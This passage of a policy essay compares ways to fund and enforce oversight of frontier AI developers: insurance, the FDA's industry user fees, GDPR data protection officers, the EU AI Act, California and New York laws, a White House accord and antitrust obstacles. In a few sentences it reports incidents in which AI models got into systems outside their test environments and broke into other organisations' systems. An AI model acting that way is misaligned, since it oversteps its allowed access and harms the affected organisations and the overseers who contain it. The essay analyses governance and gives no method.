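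The history of insurance gives some support to both sides. Trout found that insurers price rare disasters fairly well when they knowingly cover them, and very badly when they haven't thought of them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout therefore wants insurers to work through possible AI catastrophes in advance, as a US government programme already requires for terrorism.

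### Waiting for insurers

Relying on insurers may also keep a government from building up its own ability to regulate. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the United States didn't pass a general law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington and twenty after California's law on stolen data. Officials had spent much of that time hoping insurers would collect the information. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests now, though they expect regulators to struggle with many of the same problems as insurers.

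Trout calls this concern warranted but argues that the two can work together. Insurers can try out a safety measure that a government later makes compulsory. Companies may also take private rules more seriously if they expect the government to step in when those rules fail.

Insurers might also lobby to limit developers' liability, which would reduce the insurers' losses. Trout notes that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of US changes to liability law in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. A mutual might lobby harder than an ordinary insurer because developers would own it.

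Trout and his critics agree that AI companies should have to disclose more about their safeguards. Insurers could use the information to set premiums, and regulators could use it even if no insurer sold catastrophe policies. Compulsory cover would require more from the government, which would have to decide which catastrophes to include, which developers must buy cover, how much they must buy and who is liable.

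## Medicines: a regulator paid for by industry fees

A public regulator can run short of money too. In the late 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, took a median of 29 months to reach a decision. Applications piled up because the agency had too few scientists to review them, and Congress hadn't given it the money to hire more.

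For some patients the wait was a matter of life and death. The FDA estimated that each month of delay also cost a manufacturer $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) says that the FDA had spent decades asking Congress to let it charge fees. The industry mostly opposed the idea because it feared that the money would be used to pay down government debt.

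### The bargain of 1992

Drug companies dropped their opposition to the fees after the FDA agreed to target times for its reviews and they were promised that the fees would add to public funding instead of replacing it. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. By 1997 the FDA was to review 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority applications, which are for drugs expected to offer a significant improvement, within six months.

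The fees were a good deal for the companies. In the first five years, the companies together paid about $66 million a year. By the FDA's estimate, delaying a single drug for less than seven months cost the same amount.

To stop Congress from cutting its own contribution, the law lets the FDA use the fees only if public spending on drug reviews stays above a floor. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors has no such requirement. The FDA's floor is now what the agency spent from public funds in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the floor at $288 million for fiscal 2025 and the agency's spending from public funds at $399 million. Congress could therefore have cut $111 million without putting the fees at risk, but with a slightly larger cut the FDA would have lost its right to more than $1.4 billion in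 fees.

Each year the FDA calculates how much it needs to collect, starting from the previous year's target and adjusting for inflation, workload and planned hiring. It aims to raise 80 per cent of the total from annual fees on approved drugs and 20 per cent from fees on new applications. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the fees for fiscal 2025 were $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for an approved product. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal 2025, about 43 per cent of applications, measured in full-fee equivalents, incurred no fee.

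### What the money bought

| Measure | 1993 | Most recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to approve a standard application | 26.9 months | 12 months |
| Median time to approve a priority application | 20.5 months | 8 months |
| Share of drug-review costs that fees cover | 7% | 77% |
| Fee for an application with clinical data | About $100,000 | $4.3 million |

The recent approval times come from *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues for renewing the fees. Independent researchers Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers found a similar fall in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (2024), with the median review time for a new drug dropping from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after mid-2012.

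The larger staff explains part of the improvement. Companies also began to consult the FDA before applying, so their applications were more complete. The share of drugs that qualified for at least one special designation or faster route also rose, from 49 to 74 per cent. Many of these routes don't require a company to show that its drug is better than existing treatments, so patients may be getting some drugs sooner without being much better off.

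Most of the gain in speed came early. By 2006 the median had fallen to 13 months for standard applications and 6 months for priority ones, faster than the Chamber's current figure for priority drugs. Yet the FDA now collects slightly more in fees in one year than in the five years to 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The later money has paid for other things, including more meetings with companies and more safety monitoring. The FDA also has more to review, since it approved an average of 45 new drugs a year after mid-2012, up from 30 a year in the two decades before.

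The drug-review programme used 5,153 staff-years in fiscal 2025, up from 4,461 in fiscal 2021. But more money doesn't automatically lead to more hiring. The FDA's main drug centre filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle extra workload, and the programme's unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million over the year.

### Drugs already on sale

A trial with 3,000 patients will probably include nobody who suffers a side effect that affects one person in 5,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will suffer it. Drugs therefore have to be monitored after approval, but the 1992 law let the FDA spend fees only on work between a company's application and the agency's decision. Companies had agreed to pay the fees in return for faster approvals.

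In 2002 Congress allowed the FDA to use fees to monitor drugs for up to three years after approval, but only drugs approved after 1 October that year. The extra money let the agency double the number of staff who tracked side effects. The fees couldn't pay for monitoring Vioxx, an arthritis drug that was already on sale.

The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* attributes the public outcry that followed partly to earlier signs of danger. In 2007 Congress removed the three-year limit and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. It also told the FDA to build a national system that uses health-care data to find harmful drugs. The agency launched this system the next year as the Sentinel Initiative.

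The $225 million was about 8 per cent of the fees the FDA collected in those five years. It took 15 years and a scandal before the agency could spend fees on monitoring a drug's safety for as long as people took it.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A reviewer who still has doubts about a drug two weeks before the deadline can approve it, turn it down or miss the deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines. But the agency needs Congress to renew the industry fees every five years, and a missed deadline is easy to see, while a mistaken approval may not come to light for years.

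In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested whether the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. They compared drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved since 1993. They counted how many in each group later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strictest kind on a US drug label. The rate was 14 per cent for drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 per cent for the rest.

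The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records "missed a whole bunch". That July he released his raw data and new figures, which put the rate at 15 per cent among 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent among 226 others.

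After the correction, the first group's rate was three times the second's, down from almost five times. The new rates correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, the argument over individual warnings mattered. If five of those 13 had been errors, the first group's rate would have fallen to 9 per cent, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

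A later study with a longer run of data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest this may be because deadlines cut short the last weeks of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and plans for managing the drug's risks.

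Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so he had a stake in the result, as did Carpenter, who had a published finding to defend.

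The two groups of drugs may well have differed from the start. If reviewers deal with simple applications quickly and leave difficult ones until the deadline, the late approvals will include more dangerous drugs even if nobody rushes. There is therefore stronger evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions than that they made those decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that faster access to medicines could be worth any extra harm.

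Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes. The fees matter because the companies that pay them also negotiate the deadlines.

### Has the industry captured its regulator?

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) reports critics' concern that relying on fees could affect the impartiality of the FDA's scientists. Every five years the agency negotiates its goals with the industry. Patient and consumer groups can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

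*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, which argues for reforming the FDA, links faster reviews under the fee laws to a more cooperative relationship with companies. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the share of applications the FDA eventually approved rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000. The rise could reflect lower standards, or companies submitting better applications after consulting the agency.

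A company can't buy an approval with its fee, because it pays when it applies and the money goes into a common pool. Annual fees come only from approved drugs, but this gives the FDA little financial reason to approve more of them, because it sets its revenue target first and then divides it among the products. An extra approval mostly lowers the fee for everyone else.

The agency also still turns companies down. According to preliminary FDA figures, it approved 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. The Chamber complains that the FDA initially refuses too many drugs that it later approves, which suggests that the agency does not simply do what the industry wants.

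The record better fits a milder kind of influence. The industry has paid mainly for faster drug reviews, and the FDA has become much faster, while the monitoring of drugs already on sale received fee money only later. Consumer groups can ask for other priorities, but in negotiations they lack the leverage of an industry that pays $1.4 billion a year.

To replace the industry fees in fiscal 2025, Congress would have had to spend 4.4 times as much on drug reviews as it did. The emergency physicians' review argues that the fees also give Congress less reason to fund the agency. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had enough fee money in reserve for about 11 and a half weeks, so it can't easily let the programme lapse while it holds out for better terms.

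### The 2027 renewal

The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement for the next five years and took comments until 16 October. The government must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. In November a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

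Under one proposal, the FDA could extend the target date for a review once, which would give a reviewer with late doubts an alternative to approving the drug or missing the target. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about deadlines, this should reduce bad approvals, provided that managers don't treat each extension as a failure.

Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the deal as the first in 30 years to be shorter, cost less and involve less hiring than its predecessor. At an FDA meeting in April (FDA, 2026), consumer groups welcomed some of the deal's ideas on patient safety but raised concerns about transparency and public health outcomes. They also wanted independent researchers to have access to data. The Chamber supports a prompt renewal and especially likes the new meetings where companies could resolve factory problems before they delay an approval.

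### Public bodies that test AI

Governments that test AI models pay for the testing with taxes, as the US did for the FDA before 1992. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies and universities. It tests models before and after release but depends on developers' cooperation for early access.

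The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, though some of them promote the use of AI instead of checking it.

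The British institute's budget is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, or $86 million about every 19 hours. It also expects to spend more than twice the institute's budget each year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture. The comparison slightly understates the institute's resources, because it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Still, the FDA's drug-review programme costs about 20 times as much as the institute.

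AI developers could pay for public testing, as drug companies do. One such fee would be the premium Trout has suggested government charge them for disasters too large for private insurers. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding for its evaluators.

A fee would be small for the largest developers. If five of them shared the cost of a $200 million testing body equally, each would pay $40 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute. The harder problem is giving them a reason to pay. A drug company can't sell its product until the FDA approves it, so it gains from paying for more reviewers. A developer that can release a model without permission has no such reason, and may prefer the testers to stay short of staff. The fee would have to be compulsory, or come with a rule that models need approval before release.

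Each of the five AI developers would also have more influence over the testing body than a drug company usually has over the FDA. The FDA collects its annual fees on about 2,800 products, and although large companies own many of them, losing one payer would rarely matter much. If one of the five developers stopped paying, the testing body would lose a fifth of its income. A reserve of several months' spending, like the FDA's, would make a threat to stop paying less effective.

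AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too, and much shorter ones than the FDA's. A drugmaker can tolerate a ten-month review because the drug may sell for decades, but a rival could overtake an AI model in that time. If testers had three weeks and found something worrying on the twentieth day, they would need the right to extend the review, and a budget that didn't shrink when they used it.

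## Laws and accords for frontier AI developers

Unlike drug companies, AI developers are not required by any law to get approval before a release. The most direct alternative for lawmakers who want more oversight is to make companies fund their own oversight function, as the EU has done for personal data.

### An officer the company has to fund

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies, and companies that track people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator. At a hospital group, the officer might object to a plan to send patients' records to a software supplier.

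*Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires an organisation to involve its data protection officer in good time and to provide the resources the officer needs to do the work and keep their knowledge up to date. The organisation may not instruct the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management. A regulator can fine the organisation for a breach, up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

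The safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had no equivalent protection under AI law. Under a rule like Article 38, a court could have decided whether OpenAI dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information or for doing their job.

The duty to provide resources doesn't specify an amount. If an officer asks for five staff and gets two, the company can argue that two are enough. The officer could complain to the regulator, but the company would still decide the officer's pay and promotion.

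The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, checked how the role of data protection officer works in practice and published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action. Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, reports that regulators contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. The EDPB's main concerns included insufficient resources, officers' lack of expertise and their conflicts of interest.

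Only 28 per cent of those contacted replied, and organisations that neglect their officer may have been less likely to answer. About six in seven replies came from organisations, which have a reason to call the resources adequate. Officers have the opposite bias, since most people who run a department want a larger one. The survey also has no data from before 2018, so it can't show how much the law increased spending. It does show that regulators still worried about officers' resources five years after the law began requiring organisations to provide them.

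Regulators find conflicts of interest easier to prove than underfunding. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions taken in those roles. In 2022 the Berlin regulator fined an online retailer's subsidiary €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two companies that processed its customers' data. An organisation chart was enough to reveal both conflicts, but proving underfunding would require someone to work out how many people the job needs.

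### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk.

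Complying with the EU AI Act costs money, but the Act leaves the amount to the developer. A company could meet the testing duty with 10 people or 200, as long as it persuaded the European Commission that its tests were adequate.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating the budget. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires a signatory's management body to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. The chapter also divides responsibility much as banks do with their three lines of defence.

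At OpenAI, research managers and executives reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and nobody outside the company could see how often. Under the Code, a management body that never looked at such refusals would break a commitment, and the Commission could ask for the records. But the Code's term "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "necessary" is in the GDPR, so a board that looked at the figures and approved a safety share of 1 per cent might well comply.

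By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in the first four months, but that is little evidence of how strict it will be. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the investigation.

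### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

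Each company writes its own framework, so the law enforces only what the company chose to promise. This can still make budget commitments enforceable. If OpenAI had put its 20 per cent compute pledge in a framework covered by SB 53, California's attorney general could have sued it for missing the target. OpenAI could also have lawfully changed the pledge by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. A company that expects to miss a target can therefore easily avoid a violation by changing the target first, but it has to do so publicly.

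SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic danger to public authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate it. Its protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Its main requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million.

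### The largest fine and the company's revenue

OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. For a developer of that size, the maximum fines compare like this:

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $20 billion in revenue | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, duties towards the data protection officer | 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | $400 million | 2% |
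| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% |

The company would need 26 minutes to earn enough to pay California's fine, under an hour and a half for New York's, and about 11 days for the AI Act's maximum.

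If skipping the $100 million safety project described earlier broke the law, a company that cared only about fines would find the project worthwhile under the AI Act once the chance of the maximum fine exceeded one in six. Under SB 53, it would have to expect fines for more than 100 separate violations. The California law could still deter the company, because a proven violation would embarrass it and help anyone who sued it for damage, and each could cost it far more than $1 million.

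The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from the EU, and all of that depended on the model, a withdrawal would cost about $417 million a month, and the total would exceed the maximum fine in about six weeks. As with the growth limit on TD Bank, the cost would keep rising until the company fixed the problem. A withdrawal would also cut off European customers, which may make the Commission reluctant to order one.

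### Attempts to override the states

AI companies have long complained that 50 states could produce 50 sets of rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Senator Warner's office later cited that vote in opposing a new attempt at a ban. Mollenkamp reports in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and limit their access to some federal funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, but the threat to funding may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

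Since then the argument has moved towards a bargain in which federal rules would replace state rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives. A developer that already complies with California's law would lose little if the whole country adopted it, and would gain protection from stricter state laws.

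Negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A blocking power could give AI companies a reason to want well-staffed testers, just as companies that need FDA approval have a reason to want a well-staffed FDA. The risk for the states is that Congress keeps the override but weakens the rest during negotiations.

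*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the November elections.

Meanwhile, the administration was working with companies on a voluntary basis. In August it met the leading developers at the White House to settle a framework for frontier models and kept the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework makes anyone spend more on oversight.

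### The White House accord

On the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with the signatures on one of the pages. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got into systems outside their test environments.

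The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, much like those at a bank, for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

| Layer | Closest equivalent at a bank | What the company still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use | The business and its risk specialists | How much testing to do, and who can stop a release |
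| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone fixes the faults | Internal audit | The team's size, and who sets its budget |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outside auditors | The auditor's fee, time and access |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these | The board's risk or audit committee | Whether the committee can hold back a model |

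Banks also put risk specialists in a separate department to challenge the business, whereas the accord's first layer could consist entirely of engineers who report to the head of model development. The accord also has no equivalent of bank supervisors, who can punish a bank that does not put its three lines into practice.

The bigger difference is in how much companies spend. A company could meet the accord's wording, with all four layers in place, by having a three-person checking team, a $500,000 contract with an auditor and a committee that meets twice a year. Anthropic, which would also have all four layers, expects to spend about $200 million a year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture alone.

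Little of this was new for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators. Meta, xAI and Google hadn't made that promise, so the accord could change more at those companies if they apply it seriously. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can remove the directors who sit on an independent committee.

The accord sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. State law might unintentionally give it some force. SB 53 requires a company's published framework to cover internal governance, so a company that wrote the four layers into its framework would have to follow them or publish a change. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

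### Support for the accord and criticism of it

Zuckerberg said at the White House that the layers of auditing would help the public trust that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

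The accord has value beyond public relations. Six rivals agreed on a common structure in one afternoon, when Congress had produced nothing. A safety team at any of the six can now cite its chief executive's signature when it asks for an internal auditor. The accord may also help people who sue after an accident, because their lawyers could point to a standard the company had accepted. The text allows the four layers to be made law later, and a law would be easier to write once companies had tried them.

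The fourth layer might have helped in a case that became public that day. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about safety some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If those staff had also reported to a board committee, the executives could have found the warnings harder to ignore. Boeing's experience is less encouraging, since the warnings about production reached its senior executives and changed little.

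Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying. Senators never voted on the bill, so its failure doesn't show that most of them opposed it.

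Another of Warner's bills, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for not complying at $100,000 or more for every day the model stays on sale. For a model that earns $200 million a month, the minimum fine would take about 1.5 per cent of revenue. If the company had to delay the release by 21 days to comply, it would lose about $140 million in sales, equal to nearly four years of minimum fines. The rule would work on such a company only if regulators set the fine well above the minimum, or if the 21 days overlapped with testing it had already planned.

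A different criticism comes from economics. In the model of a three-way race described earlier, Gan finds that audits can lower the danger but don't change what a company gains by being faster. Suppose audits make safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because the audits make it safer to go faster, all three companies raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute. The chance then falls only to 66 per cent, so about a quarter of the improvement is lost. A law that made the four layers compulsory would have the same weakness, because each company would still choose its own speed.

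Gan's model leaves out the auditing, so it can't be used to judge how well the accord's audits work. It also leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a fault serious enough to delay a release. Such a finding would slow the companies down for a while, but only if their managers or boards chose to act on it.

### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said publicly that AI development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that any of them could slow their own company at any time. Competition, the prospect of stock market listings and pressure from the White House to stay ahead of China discourage them from doing so. Amodei therefore proposed that companies and governments coordinate common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

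An agreement between AI companies to delay releases could be illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids US competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Suppose three companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and plan to release a better model in January, but agree to wait until July because of safety concerns. Each subscriber pays $120 over those six months for an older product, and no company risks losing customers to a rival's newer one. A cartel that wanted to save money on research would make the same agreement.

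Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its members shouldn't compete on price, because cheap engineering could lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that judgement to Congress. A president's approval doesn't make an agreement legal either. In a 1940 case, oil companies said that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the court ruled that this gave them no immunity because Congress hadn't authorised it.

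Public statements like those of Amodei, Altman and Musk don't necessarily amount to an agreement, because rivals can independently reach the same opinion and announce it. Customers could still sue, and even a weak case costs money to defend. That risk gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff away from meetings with rivals.

The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord covers controls rather than the speed of development.

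ABC News reports that Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Much safety work needs neither. A company can test its models more thoroughly, pay outside evaluators and give safety research more chips on its own. It can also cooperate with rivals in some ways. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of automatically ruling them illegal. An agreement that every company will spend at least 10 per cent of its research compute on safety would probably be easier to defend than a promise to delay the next model, though it might delay the model too. An exemption would matter most for a limit on speed, which accounts for nearly all the reduction in risk in Gan's model.

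The objection to an antitrust exemption is that companies could abuse it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve the problem, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI developers with an exemption could similarly agree not to pay for an expensive safeguard, or they could set standards that a start-up couldn't afford to meet.

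In 2020 the US government used an emergency production law to protect companies from antitrust claims when they coordinated supplies of medical equipment, with officials present at their meetings. A waiver for AI could limit the danger in the same way, and could cover only research speed and safety standards, leaving prices and sales under the ordinary rules. Gan also favours this separation but accepts that the model doesn't prove an exemption harmless.

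Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. The companies would then be obeying a law instead of agreeing with one another, and antitrust law already allows competitors to lobby together for such a law.
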